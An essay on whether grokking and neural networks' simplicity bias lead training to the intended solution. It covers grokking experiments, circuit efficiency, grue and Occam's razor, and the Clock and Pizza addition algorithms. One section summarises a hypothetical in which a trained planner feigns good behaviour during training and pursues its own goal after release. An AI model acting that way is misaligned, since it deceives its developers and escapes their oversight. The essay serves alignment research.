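# Does a preference for simple general solutions lead training to the intended solution?

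## Grokking and the argument drawn from it

Grokking occurs when a neural network that already fits its training examples starts, after much further training, to answer unseen examples correctly. A team at OpenAI reported the effect in January 2022, on small arithmetic tasks, and borrowed the word from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who used it for very thorough understanding. The team discovered the effect by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, and the network became accurate on new examples long after engineers would normally have given up on it.

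The designers of a machine-learning system usually have a behaviour in mind, but they give the system examples, and many different rules fit any finite set of examples. Some people infer from grokking that if long training replaces a clumsy fit with a simple rule, it may also lead to the rule the designers meant, even in tasks beyond arithmetic. Training itself would then solve part of the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Others see the same experiments as a warning.

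### Training, loss and weight decay

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding numbers, some of which, called weights, are adjusted during training. The training procedure, gradient descent, works in many steps. At each step it runs the network on some training examples, computes a loss that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, the usual loss on one example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer.

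Accuracy is a cruder measure than loss. Training accuracy is the share of training examples on which the network's most probable answer is right. Test accuracy (or validation accuracy) is the same share on examples that researchers never use to adjust the weights. A network with 100% training accuracy can still lower its loss. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.95 to 0.99 leaves accuracy unchanged but reduces the loss on that example from about 0.05 to about 0.01. So training does not stop when the network gets every training example right.

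High training accuracy with poor test accuracy indicates a memorising solution, which fits the training examples one by one. A general solution also fits unseen examples from the same source.

Many training procedures add weight decay, a term that steadily shrinks the weights. In the textbook version, training lowers the sum

loss + λ‖*w*‖²

where ‖*w*‖ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Of two weight settings with the same loss, the one with the smaller norm now scores better.

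### The experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models, here with about 400,000 weights) to fill in tables. Each table shows the results of an operation on two inputs, such as division modulo 97, which works on the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps round like a clock face. With only seven numbers, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10 and 10 wraps round to 3. The network sees each number as an arbitrary symbol, not as digits, so it can learn what a symbol stands for only from the equations that contain that symbol. *Grokking* compares the task to a Sudoku, because some cells of the table are given and the network has to supply the rest.

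In the best-known run, the network trained on a random half of the division table, or 4,656 of 9,312 equations. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. For much of that time the test loss was rising, and an engineer watching the curves would have seen ordinary overfitting, in which a network fits its training data at the expense of its performance on other data.

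The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network is trained on. For a table of 120 permutations that Power and colleagues also used, when training data made up 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Over five points, that compounds to a factor of five to eight. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together, so there was little delay.

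Weight decay helped more than any other change to the training procedure. With it, the network needed less than half as much data as it did with most of the alternatives. But the network could also generalise without weight decay, which was turned off for the million-step run to show how late generalisation can begin. Any explanation of grokking based on weight decay alone is therefore incomplete.

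The network failed to generalise on some tables. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, it only memorised the training data within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. Yet it did generalise on a piecewise operation, "divide if *y* is odd, otherwise subtract". A mathematician would probably call the polynomial tidier, so having a short formula evidently does not determine whether the network generalises.

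Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, built a task that makes the change easier to see. Their network reads strings of thirty 1s and 0s and reports whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits are noise. Trained on 1,200 strings, the network at first had large weights on all thirty positions and got only the training strings right. Later the weights on the noise digits shrank almost to zero, and test accuracy jumped when the last of them did. Most weights had been changing smoothly the whole time. The training loss even rose a little before the jump, because the smaller weights fit the training strings slightly less well.

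The same researchers trained more than a thousand networks on this task and found that grokking depends on the settings. As they increased weight decay, the outcome changed from memorisation to grokking, then to immediate generalisation, and finally to learning nothing. On modular addition, they also found a small network, trained without weight decay, that began to generalise and then switched to memorising.

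### From grokking to the intended solution

The optimistic argument needs three premises.

1. Training prefers simple solutions. "Prefers" is shorthand here: among weight settings that fit the training data about equally well, training tends to end at one that is simple by some measure.
2. The simplest solution that fits is a general one. Storing thousands of separate answers takes more machinery than one rule that produces them all.
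3. The general solution is the intended one, meaning that it behaves as the designers want on every input the system will meet, including inputs unlike the training examples.

Each premise could fail while the other two hold, so each needs its own evidence. Grokking research mostly concerns the step from fitting to generalising. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) treats the two effects as one phenomenon, in which training favours patterns that generalise better but take longer to learn. In double descent, test performance worsens and then recovers as networks grow or train longer. Neel Nanda, who reverse-engineered a network that had grokked modular addition, told Quanta Magazine, "Generalization is simpler for the same [level of] performance". Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) state this more precisely in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, arguing that the general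 solution produces more confident answers for the same weight norm.

There is also a plausible explanation for why networks memorise first, if memorisation is the less efficient solution. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, Vikrant Varma suggested that a network can memorise one example at a time, with each bringing a small, immediate gain, while a general solution has several components that are of little use until all are in place. He said his paper largely leaves the slowness of the general solution unexplained.

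Test accuracy cannot show that the general solution is the intended one. The held-back examples come from the same source as the training examples, so a high score on them shows that a solution is general, but not how it behaves on other kinds of input. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that two networks can do equally well on the training set but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and therefore generalise differently. The researchers conclude that standard testing is not enough to assure the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems.

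### Pope's hypothesis

Quintin Pope's *Hypothesis* (2022), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, offered one of the earliest explanations of why training should favour generality. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out some identifiable computation. Pope proposes that gradient descent favours general circuits because they produce correct answers on more of the training examples, and each of those examples strengthens them.

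His toy case has two training pairs: the input (*x*₁, *y*₁) with the answer *f*(*x*₁, *y*₁), and the input (*x*₂, *y*₂) with the answer *f*(*x*₂, *y*₂). A transformer could store them in two attention heads, which are components that detect a pattern in the input and write something to the output in response. One head would detect the first input and write the first answer, and the other would do the same for the second. Alternatively, a single head could detect either input and write the matching answer.

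When the first pair comes up in training, gradient descent strengthens whatever produced the first answer. In the two-head arrangement, this strengthens only one head. The other head decays until its own pair comes up again, because training on other examples tends to erode what a network has learned and is not currently using. Both pairs strengthen the shared head. With thousands of examples, a circuit that serves only one of them weakens nearly all the time. Pope expects small circuits to merge into larger ones by this process until one circuit computes the true operation. Weight decay and the randomness of the training steps would speed up the merging by wearing away the small circuits faster.

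Both arrangements in the toy case are memorisation, as Pope points out, and both would probably fail on unseen data. He measures a circuit's generality by the number of training examples it gets right. To reach solutions that are general in the ordinary sense, he also needs to claim that at some stage a circuit can get more training examples right only by modelling the process that generated them. He marks this part of the post as more speculative and says he had not confirmed the hypothesis by experiment. Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues have since proposed something similar for large language models in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*. They suggest that examples that push the weights in the same direction lead to solutions that those examples share.

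If Pope is right about the mechanism, it reinforces circuits only for how much of the training set they cover. A proxy is a rule that agrees with the intended one on all or most of the training data and differs from it elsewhere. If the two rules agree on all of the training data, a circuit for the proxy gets exactly as much reinforcement as a circuit for the intended rule. The hypothesis supports the first two premises but neither supports nor weakens the third.

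Pope sees reasons for both hope and concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. He speculates that capable systems may acquire a general habit of explaining many things with a few principles, as he thinks humans have, and notes that moral philosophers have long tried to find a universal theory behind scattered ethical judgements. If machine-learning systems have the same tendency, perhaps people could steer it in a good direction. But nobody knows which habit of generalising a system would pick up, and it could affect behaviour in ways that the training data do not reveal. He also worries that encouraging early results may not hold for more capable systems. Systems of roughly human ability may settle on concepts close to human ones, because those are the useful ones at that level, while more capable systems could find concepts that cover still more situations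 and that people do not share.

### Only two solutions?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who later co-authored the paper by Varma and colleagues, defended a rival explanation in the comments under Pope's post. He argued that a memorising function is so complicated that training gets it only to about 95% confidence in the right answers. On this account, the network then drifts until it arrives at the general function, which is simple enough to reach 99%, and stays there.

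Shah proposed a test. If the network only has to become confident in a function it has already found, a much higher learning rate (the size of each training step) should speed up grokking once it has begun. Tom Lieberum tried this on modular addition, where a tenfold increase worked but a hundredfold increase ruined accuracy. In Pope's runs, a fiftyfold increase sped up convergence, while a tenfold increase prevented it. No increase helped in Lieberum's runs on the permutation table. Shah conceded that this seemed to count against his explanation, and Pope did not think faster convergence would have favoured either account. Later work also counts against the idea that a network drifts after memorising until it happens to find the general algorithm. The post *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* disputes this idea, and in Nanda's analysis the general circuit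 forms while the network is still memorising.

A passing remark of Shah's has held up better. He thought it a big clue that grokking had turned up in such a simple mathematical setting, where there might be "only two solutions", memorisation and the true circuit. In most networks, he suggested, partly general circuits combine step by step into slightly more general ones, so test accuracy improves smoothly. On his account, grokking appears where there are no useful intermediate circuits. *Omnigrok* (2022) fits this reasonably well: it reports grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but in a slightly non-standard set-up and usually in a weaker form. The paper itself, however, attributes the difference to how networks learn to represent their inputs.

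If Shah is right about the two solutions, grokking is close to useless as evidence for the third premise. With two candidates, a network that leaves memorisation behind has only one place to go, and that place is the intended solution. Nothing had to select the intended rule from among several general ones. The construction of the task guarantees as much. The division table has 9,312 cells, each of them is in either the training half or the test half, and no other input exists. A network that fills in every cell correctly is right about everything that anyone could ask it. (Several algorithms can do the filling in, and modular addition alone has a whole family of trigonometric ones, but they all give the same answers.)

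Most tasks that matter in practice are not closed in this way. A system trained on one set of conversations or images will meet others of kinds that training did not sample, and several general solutions may agree on everything in the training distribution but differ outside it. Moving past memorisation therefore rules out some solutions without determining which general rule the network has learned. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of the tasks that networks now do. Its small share of those tasks is less of a problem for the inference to intended solutions than the fact that it is closed.

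### A pessimistic use of the same evidence

The 2022 post *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* starts from the first two premises but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network, or in this post a circuit within one, that searches for plans that serve some goal. That goal may differ from the one the designers used in training.

The post imagines an agent that has memorised an excellent policy for a rich environment: in this situation do this, in that situation do that. Training continues, with a mild pressure towards simplicity. A circuit that notices regularities and makes plans could be much simpler than the memorised list. At first its plans match the list only in some straightforward set of situations *S*. Handing those over to the planner still pays if

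complexity of the memorised policy on *S* > complexity of the planner + complexity of specifying *S*.

As the planner improves, *S* grows, and more of the memorised policy becomes redundant. This is the same explanation as for grokking, with a planner in place of the arithmetic circuit.

However, training only checks whether the planner's choices match the good policy in the situations that come up. The post calls the planner's preferences about anything else "arbitrary". It then describes how this could end badly. The planner takes over a subtask that nobody can easily inspect, and does it so well that it has capacity to spare. It works out what training is selecting for and behaves accordingly. The developers see an excellent product and release it. Once in use, the planner notices that the inputs have changed and the selection has stopped, and it starts to pursue its own goal.

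Before the release, that planner would pass any test of generality the developers could run on examples from the training source, and by assumption it is also the simple solution. So a reader can accept that training prefers simple solutions and that simple solutions generalise, and still not know whether to expect the optimist's outcome or this one.

The post infers from grokking that a compact computation can displace a memorised one. That is fair, but the compact computation in the arithmetic experiments is a fixed piece of trigonometry with no goals in it. The post assumes that a planner would be the simpler option in a realistic task. Another post, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, rejects this as a general rule, but grants that in some domains a bias towards simplicity could lead training to a network that searches. LawrenceC, commenting on the original post, objected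 that grokking occurs in set-ups materially different from the way language models learn, so it supplies no mechanism for the process the post describes. He drew the more modest lesson that simple general solutions often exist, that they need many parts of the network to line up, and that training tends to favour them when there is enough data.

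## What "simple" means, and which kind of simplicity training prefers

The first premise of the optimistic argument is that training prefers simple solutions. Its defenders have at least four measures of simplicity in mind, and these can rank the same two solutions in opposite orders.

Weight norm is one measure of simplicity, as long as the comparison holds output strength fixed. By this measure, a solution is simple if it can give its answers at a given confidence with small weights. Another measure, description length, is the number of bits needed to state a rule in a fixed language. Its ideal form, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the rule. No algorithm can compute that length for every rule, so experimenters usually substitute the size of a compressed file.

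The low-loss region around a solution is broad if many weights can change a good deal before the loss rises. Training is more likely to end up somewhere inside a broad region. The local learning coefficient is one estimate of breadth. Finally, some people call a solution simple if gradient descent reaches it quickly.

These measures rank solutions differently in grokking. In the division run by Power and colleagues, the network memorised its equations long before it generalised, so the memorising solution is simpler if measured by how quickly it is learned. But it is far more complex by description length, because a plain list of 4,656 answers takes about 6.6 bits per answer, or roughly 31,000 bits, while a program that divides modulo 97 fits in a few lines. Weight norm gives the same ranking as description length here, but only if the training set is large enough.

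### Circuit efficiency

The dependence on the size of the training set comes from the theory of Varma and colleagues. A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. Once the right answer has the highest logit, larger logits lower the loss further by making the network more confident. Larger logits usually come from larger weights, but weight decay pushes the weights to be smaller.

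Suppose two circuits in the same network both give the right answers on the training set. The more efficient circuit is the one that produces larger logits from the same weight norm. Gradient descent can reduce the sum of loss and penalty by strengthening the efficient circuit and letting the other shrink. Test accuracy rises if the efficient circuit is the general one.

According to Varma and colleagues, three conditions together are sufficient for grokking:

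1. The task has a general circuit and a memorising circuit, and both do well on the training data.
2. The general circuit is more efficient.
3. The general circuit takes longer to learn.

They checked this in a simulation with two hard-coded lookup tables, one right on all inputs and one right only on the training inputs. Gradient descent adjusted only how strongly each table contributed to the output. When the general table required a norm of 1 and the memorising table a norm of 2, and the general table started much more slowly, the simulation reproduced the grokking curves. When they raised the general table's required norm to 4, the test loss never fell. When both tables could grow equally fast, the test loss fell along with the training loss, without delay. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

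Varma and colleagues explain why the general circuit would be more efficient by considering what happens when one training example is added. A general circuit already gets the new example right, so it needs no extra weight norm. A memorising circuit has to store the example, which requires either more norm or lower confidence on other examples. The memorising circuit therefore becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the general circuit's efficiency stays the same. With only a handful of examples, memorising should be more efficient, so there is a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient.

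To test the argument, the researchers compared networks that only memorised with networks that only generalised. They made the memorisers by training on addition modulo 113 with random answers, which left no rule to learn. They made the generalisers by training on large datasets and keeping the networks whose logits came almost entirely from the known trigonometric method for modular addition. As the dataset grew, the memorisers needed a larger norm to produce the same logits, while the generalisers did not. But the results varied a lot with the random starting weights, and at the extremes some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

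The theory also predicted two effects that, as far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had reported. In one of them, which they call ungrokking, a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if training continues on a subset below the critical size, because memorising then incurs a smaller weight-decay penalty. They trained networks on all 12,769 equations of the addition table and then continued on small subsets. Training accuracy stayed perfect, but below a certain subset size test accuracy collapsed to near zero. The strength of weight decay barely affected where the collapse occurred. The theory implies this too, because the critical size depends on how the two circuits compare and not on the strength of the penalty on both.

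The other effect is semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy when the two circuits are about evenly matched. It was hard to produce. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training equations, at least six showed it clearly at the end. In one of these, test accuracy settled at 83%. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. One, with 1,532 equations, stayed at about 55% for ten million passes and then rose to 100%. The researchers suspect that gradient descent had by then found an even more efficient general circuit.

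These predictions are impressive, and ungrokking matters particularly for the optimistic argument. The network had already learned the right rule for every cell of the table, but it lost the rule when the training set shrank, because memorising the smaller set required a smaller weight norm than the rule did. So whether the general solution is also the simple one, measured by weight norm, depends on the amount of data as well as on the rule.

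A network's training history matters too. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 equations, whereas networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification. In related runs on small datasets, networks that started from the general solution always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so gradient descent from random weights had missed a better solution. A preference for efficient circuits therefore doesn't guarantee that training finds the most efficient one.

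The account also relies on weight decay, but grokking can occur without it. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent has some other, similar effect that adds to that of weight decay. Another limit is that the account keeps Shah's assumption that nothing useful lies between memorisation and the general circuit. In a language model, many circuits contribute spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on. None of them fits the training data perfectly by itself, so even defining efficiency is harder.

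Efficiency depends only on training loss and weight norm. If two general circuits agreed on the training data, weight decay would strengthen the more efficient one, whether or not it was the one the designers intended.

### Other penalties, other kinds of simplicity

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with either a sparsity penalty or a low-rank penalty, and networks trained on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97 still grokked. The sparsity penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. The low-rank penalty favours weight matrices whose rows are all mixtures of a few basic patterns.

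The explanation is fairly intuitive. Training lowers the sum

loss + β*h*(*w*)

where *h* is the penalty and β its strength. If β is small, the loss dominates at first and the weights move to some nearby setting that fits the data. Once the fit is nearly perfect, the loss has almost no slope left, and the weak penalty decides where the weights go next. Under an assumption about the loss near the starting weights, Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues prove that this second phase takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(αβ), where α is the size of each training step. Halving the penalty doubles the wait. But the late drift leads to a general solution only if the penalty favours one, and the theorem cannot supply that condition.

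In the runs with a sparsity penalty, the ordinary weight norm rose while the networks generalised. This shows that a falling norm, which several earlier papers had used as a sign of grokking, isn't a reliable one. The result doesn't refute Varma and colleagues, who measure efficiency by the norm for a given logit. Efficiency in that sense can improve while the total norm rises, provided the logits rise faster.

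A bigger problem for any general appeal to simplicity is that the penalty may not match the task. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues set up a problem in which gradient descent had to recover a hidden list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements, each a weighted sum of those numbers. With a sparsity penalty, it first fitted the measurements and much later recovered the list. With weight decay alone and large starting weights, the error on new measurements also changed abruptly late in training, as in grokking, but the result was not the hidden list. The researchers call this "grokking without understanding", and it can occur even with too few measurements for any method to recover the list.

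A case with two unknown numbers, *a* and *b*, shows why. Suppose the only measurement is 2*a* + *b* = 2. The solution with the smallest norm is *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4, since spreading the total over both numbers keeps the sum of squares low. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Both fit the measurement perfectly, so which one is right depends on the true values. If those are *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, both measures of simplicity give the wrong answer, even though (0, 2) is as sparse as (1, 0). A preference for sparse solutions recovers a sparse truth only when there are enough suitable measurements.

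Designers influence which kind of simplicity training prefers even when they add no penalty. In the sparse problem, Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues could drop the sparsity penalty if they represented each unknown number as a product of several weights and started from small values. The added depth changed the path gradient descent took and made sparse solutions more likely, although the network could express the same answers as before.

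### Grue and the choice of language

A rule's description length depends on the language used to describe it. This is a difficulty for the view that description length is the real measure of simplicity, whatever the network, and that penalties on weights are crude stand-ins for it.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). For some future time *t*, an object is "grue" if it is green and examined before *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after *t*.

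Whether the "green" rule or the "grue" rule is shorter depends on which words a language treats as basic. In English, "grue" seems contrived because its definition includes a date. Goodman added a second word, "bleen", for objects that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem contrived to them. Goodman thought we should generalize using the words that people have successfully used for predictions in the past, rather than rely on simplicity.

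Information theory offers a partial escape, the invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s. Take two programming languages, *A* and *B*, each of which can express every computation. Then there is a constant *c* such that, for every rule *f*,

|*K*_A(*f*) − *K*_B(*f*)| ≤ *c*

where *K*_A(*f*) is the length in bits of the shortest program for *f* in language *A*. The proof is short. To run a program from *B* in *A*, write an interpreter for *B* in *A* and put it in front of the program. The interpreter has a fixed length, so no rule costs more than that length extra. The same works in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

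The constant doesn't depend on the rule, so theorists can often ignore it when they study rules of unlimited length. But it can determine which of two particular rules counts as simpler. Changing languages may shift each rule's length by up to *c* bits, in opposite directions, so the theorem guarantees the same ranking in both languages only if the two lengths differ by more than 2*c* bits. An interpreter for one ordinary programming language, written in another, easily takes many thousands of bits. "Green" and "grue" differ by only one clause about a date, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that both languages rank them the same way.

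The choice of language matters much more for some premises of the optimistic argument than for others. Memorising half of the division table takes about 31,000 bits, while the rule for division takes very few in any language with ordinary arithmetic. A language could reverse that ranking only if it had the list of answers more or less built in, so the claim that one rule is simpler than thousands of stored answers holds in most languages. But the intended rule and a proxy may differ by a single condition, as green and grue do. Which of those is simpler can easily depend on the language, and the invariance theorem doesn't settle it.

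A neural network's designers partly fix its language when they choose its architecture and the form of its inputs. A network that classifies emeralds from photographs can learn "grue" only if the photographs carry some information about the date, such as a timestamp or the effects of cameras changing over the years. Power and colleagues' networks failed to generalize on the tidy polynomial, which suggests that a network's language need not match a mathematician's.

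### What the theorems cover

Mathematical results in statistical learning theory connect simplicity with good performance on new data. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that those results concern a different kind of simplicity from the one people now attribute to neural networks.

A basic result of this sort goes as follows. Before seeing any data, fix a list of *N* rules. Draw *m* training examples at random and choose a rule from the list that gets all of them right. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

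(ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

With a million rules, 1,000 examples and δ = 1%, the limit is about 1.8%. The limit depends on the number of rules but not their form, so a list of a million very complicated rules gets the same guarantee as a list of a million simple ones. For infinite collections of rules, theorists replace *N* with a measure of capacity, which is roughly how flexibly the collection can fit arbitrary data. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that capacity belongs to the whole collection, called the model class, and not to the individual rule that training picks out. The number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to capacity. For example, the curves sin(α*x*) have a single parameter, α, but infinite capacity.

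Modern networks don't meet the conditions of these theorems. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2017) replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones. Ordinary networks still fitted them almost perfectly, which means they are not a simple model class. Yet the same networks did well on new images when trained on the true labels, even without weight decay or the other usual methods of preventing overfitting.

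Many researchers think trained models generalise because training prefers simple rules among those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues divide this explanation into steps. Training must somehow choose between rules that fit equally well. Researchers find a mathematical property that training favours, such as a small norm or a short description, and call it simplicity. They then conclude that favouring it is good for generalisation. In the classical theory, a theorem justifies that conclusion. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that researchers here rely on the word "simplicity" instead, which makes a substantive assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor. They know of no comparable theorem connecting the simplicity of a single fitted model to generalisation, though they don't claim to have surveyed every result.

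There is a candidate, however. Fix a language in advance, and write *K*(*f*) for the length of rule *f* in that language (for a code in which no rule's description begins another's). With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

error on new examples ≤ training error + √((*K*(*f*) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*m*)

This bound gives each rule a guarantee that depends on the rule's length, but the proof does not require the language to be a sensible one. It splits the permitted probability of failure, δ, between the rules and gives a rule of length *K* the share 2^(−*K*). If a rule takes 1,000 bits, there are 50,000 training examples and δ = 1%, the upper limit on the rule's error is about 8 percentage points above its training error. In a language where the same rule takes 100,000 bits, the limit is about 83 points above the training error, which makes it practically useless. Both limits are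 valid. The bound is informative only if the rules that fit the data are short in whichever language was chosen, and whether they are depends on the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this objection to modern versions of such bounds, which researchers have applied to compressed neural networks with some success.

They seem right about the logic, but the gap is narrower than "no theorem" suggests. The remaining question is whether the rules behind real data are short in the language that a network's architecture and training effectively define.

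### Do networks have a suitable bias?

The best reply to this argument is that the question is empirical. In *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that good performance needs a flexible set of possible rules, a loss that penalises poor fit, and a bias towards the simpler of the rules that fit. Building on work by Goldblum and colleagues (2024), he describes neural networks as biased towards low Kolmogorov complexity. On this view, if the networks people use have a bias that suits real data, it doesn't matter much that some conceivable language would reverse the simplicity ranking.

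Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested the bias directly on a small problem in which networks took seven binary digits as input and answered 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. The researchers set the weights at random a hundred million times, without any training, and recorded which function the network computed each time. They measured each function's complexity by how well its list of 128 answers compressed. The probability of getting a given function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

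This connects description length with breadth, because a function that random weights often produce occupies a large share of the space of weight settings. That is a share of the whole space, which isn't quite the same as the breadth of the region around one solution. The number of functions of complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*, so a learner that picked evenly among all functions that fit the data would nearly always end up with a complicated one. In the standard networks, the probability of each function fell exponentially with its complexity, at about the rate needed to cancel that growth.

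To test whether the simplicity bias causes good generalisation, Mingard and colleagues weakened it in one type of network by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The version with the weaker bias did markedly worse on simple target functions, even though its simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. The remaining bias was too weak to offset the number of complicated functions. A learner without any bias, choosing at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance.

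*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), a preprint of the same work, tested whether gradient descent adds a bias beyond that of random weights. It compared the functions that training reached with those expected from drawing random weights and keeping only the settings that fit the training data. The two distributions were close. At least in this small system, most of the preference for simple functions seems to be there before training starts.

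I find this the strongest evidence for the first premise, because the experiment varies the bias and measures the effect. The effect also depends on the target function. On very complex targets, networks with a strong bias and networks with a weak one both did badly. No learner beats any other on average across all possible targets. Teney and colleagues (2025), whom Sterkenburg and colleagues cite, argue that the simplicity bias of common networks suits image classification but is inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

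A preference for simplicity can be too strong even when the target is simple. In the runs by Mingard and colleagues, the function that the strongly biased network learned most often was typically simpler than the target. It agreed with the target on all 64 training inputs but was wrong on some of the others.

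## One function, several algorithms: modular addition and group multiplication

Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of a function by compressing its list of answers, so their measure does not depend on how a network computes those answers. A function in this sense only pairs inputs with answers. Addition modulo 12, for instance, pairs 10 and 5 with 3. An algorithm is a procedure for producing the answers, and one function usually has several. One algorithm for this sum counts up five steps from 10, returning to 0 after 11. Another adds 10 and 5 and subtracts 12. A third looks up the answer in a table with 144 cells.

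Designers who want a network to learn addition normally want it to compute the right function, whatever algorithm it uses. Small arithmetic networks are among the few that researchers have analyzed closely enough to tell whether training also leads to a particular algorithm.

### The Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. They trained it on a random 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. They found that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation, a method that Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

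It is easiest to follow with twelve numbers, spaced 30° apart, so that the number *n* sits at an angle of 30° × *n*. To add 10 and 5:

1. Look up the two points. The number 10 sits at 300°, with coordinates (cos 300°, sin 300°) = (0.5, −0.866). The number 5 sits at 150°, with coordinates (−0.866, 0.5).
2. Combine the coordinates with the school formulas for adding angles, cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* and sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*. The result is (0, 1), the point at 90°.
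3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from that point. The number 3 sits at exactly 90° and scores 1. Its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

300° + 150° = 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, so no step has to subtract 12. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line. A slide rule would need an extra step to wrap round.

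With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so the answer next to the right one would score 0.998. The network gets a wider gap by using several circles at once. On a circle with frequency *k*, the number *n* sits at an angle of 360° × *kn*/113, so consecutive numbers are *k* places apart. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its score for a candidate answer *c* is roughly a weighted sum of five waves:

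cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), added up over the five values of *k*

All five waves peak together only at the right answer. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

Much of the evidence for this account comes from removing or replacing parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. Replacing the activity of those neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines raised the loss by 3% and didn't change accuracy.

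Representing numbers as waves suits a network that receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, though a programmer would not write addition this way. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, adding a constant to a number multiplies each of its waves by a fixed factor. A few shared waves can therefore replace thousands of separate table entries. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same products of sines and cosines in a very different kind of network, an image generator that receives pictures representing two numbers and draws the picture for their sum.

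### The Pizza

The Clock multiplies coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. A transformer can do this with attention, the part of the network that sets how much each position in the input contributes, based on the input. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 59 with attention held constant, so the two numbers always contributed in the same proportions. These networks still reached full accuracy, but many used another algorithm.

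The Pizza also places both numbers on a circle, then takes the midpoint between them. In the twelve-number example, 10 and 5 have their midpoint at (−0.183, −0.183), which lies in the direction 225°, half of 450°. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the direction 45°, half of 90°. The two midpoints are on a straight line through the centre, on opposite sides of it. Doubling the angle turns both directions into 90°, the position of 3. The algorithm is called the Pizza because the midpoints lie inside the circle, where each possible answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices.

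Doubling an angle sounds as if it needs multiplication too, but absolute values are enough, because for any angle *t*

|cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*

The neurons in these networks pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Two of them can produce the absolute value of *x*, one handling *x* and the other −*x*.

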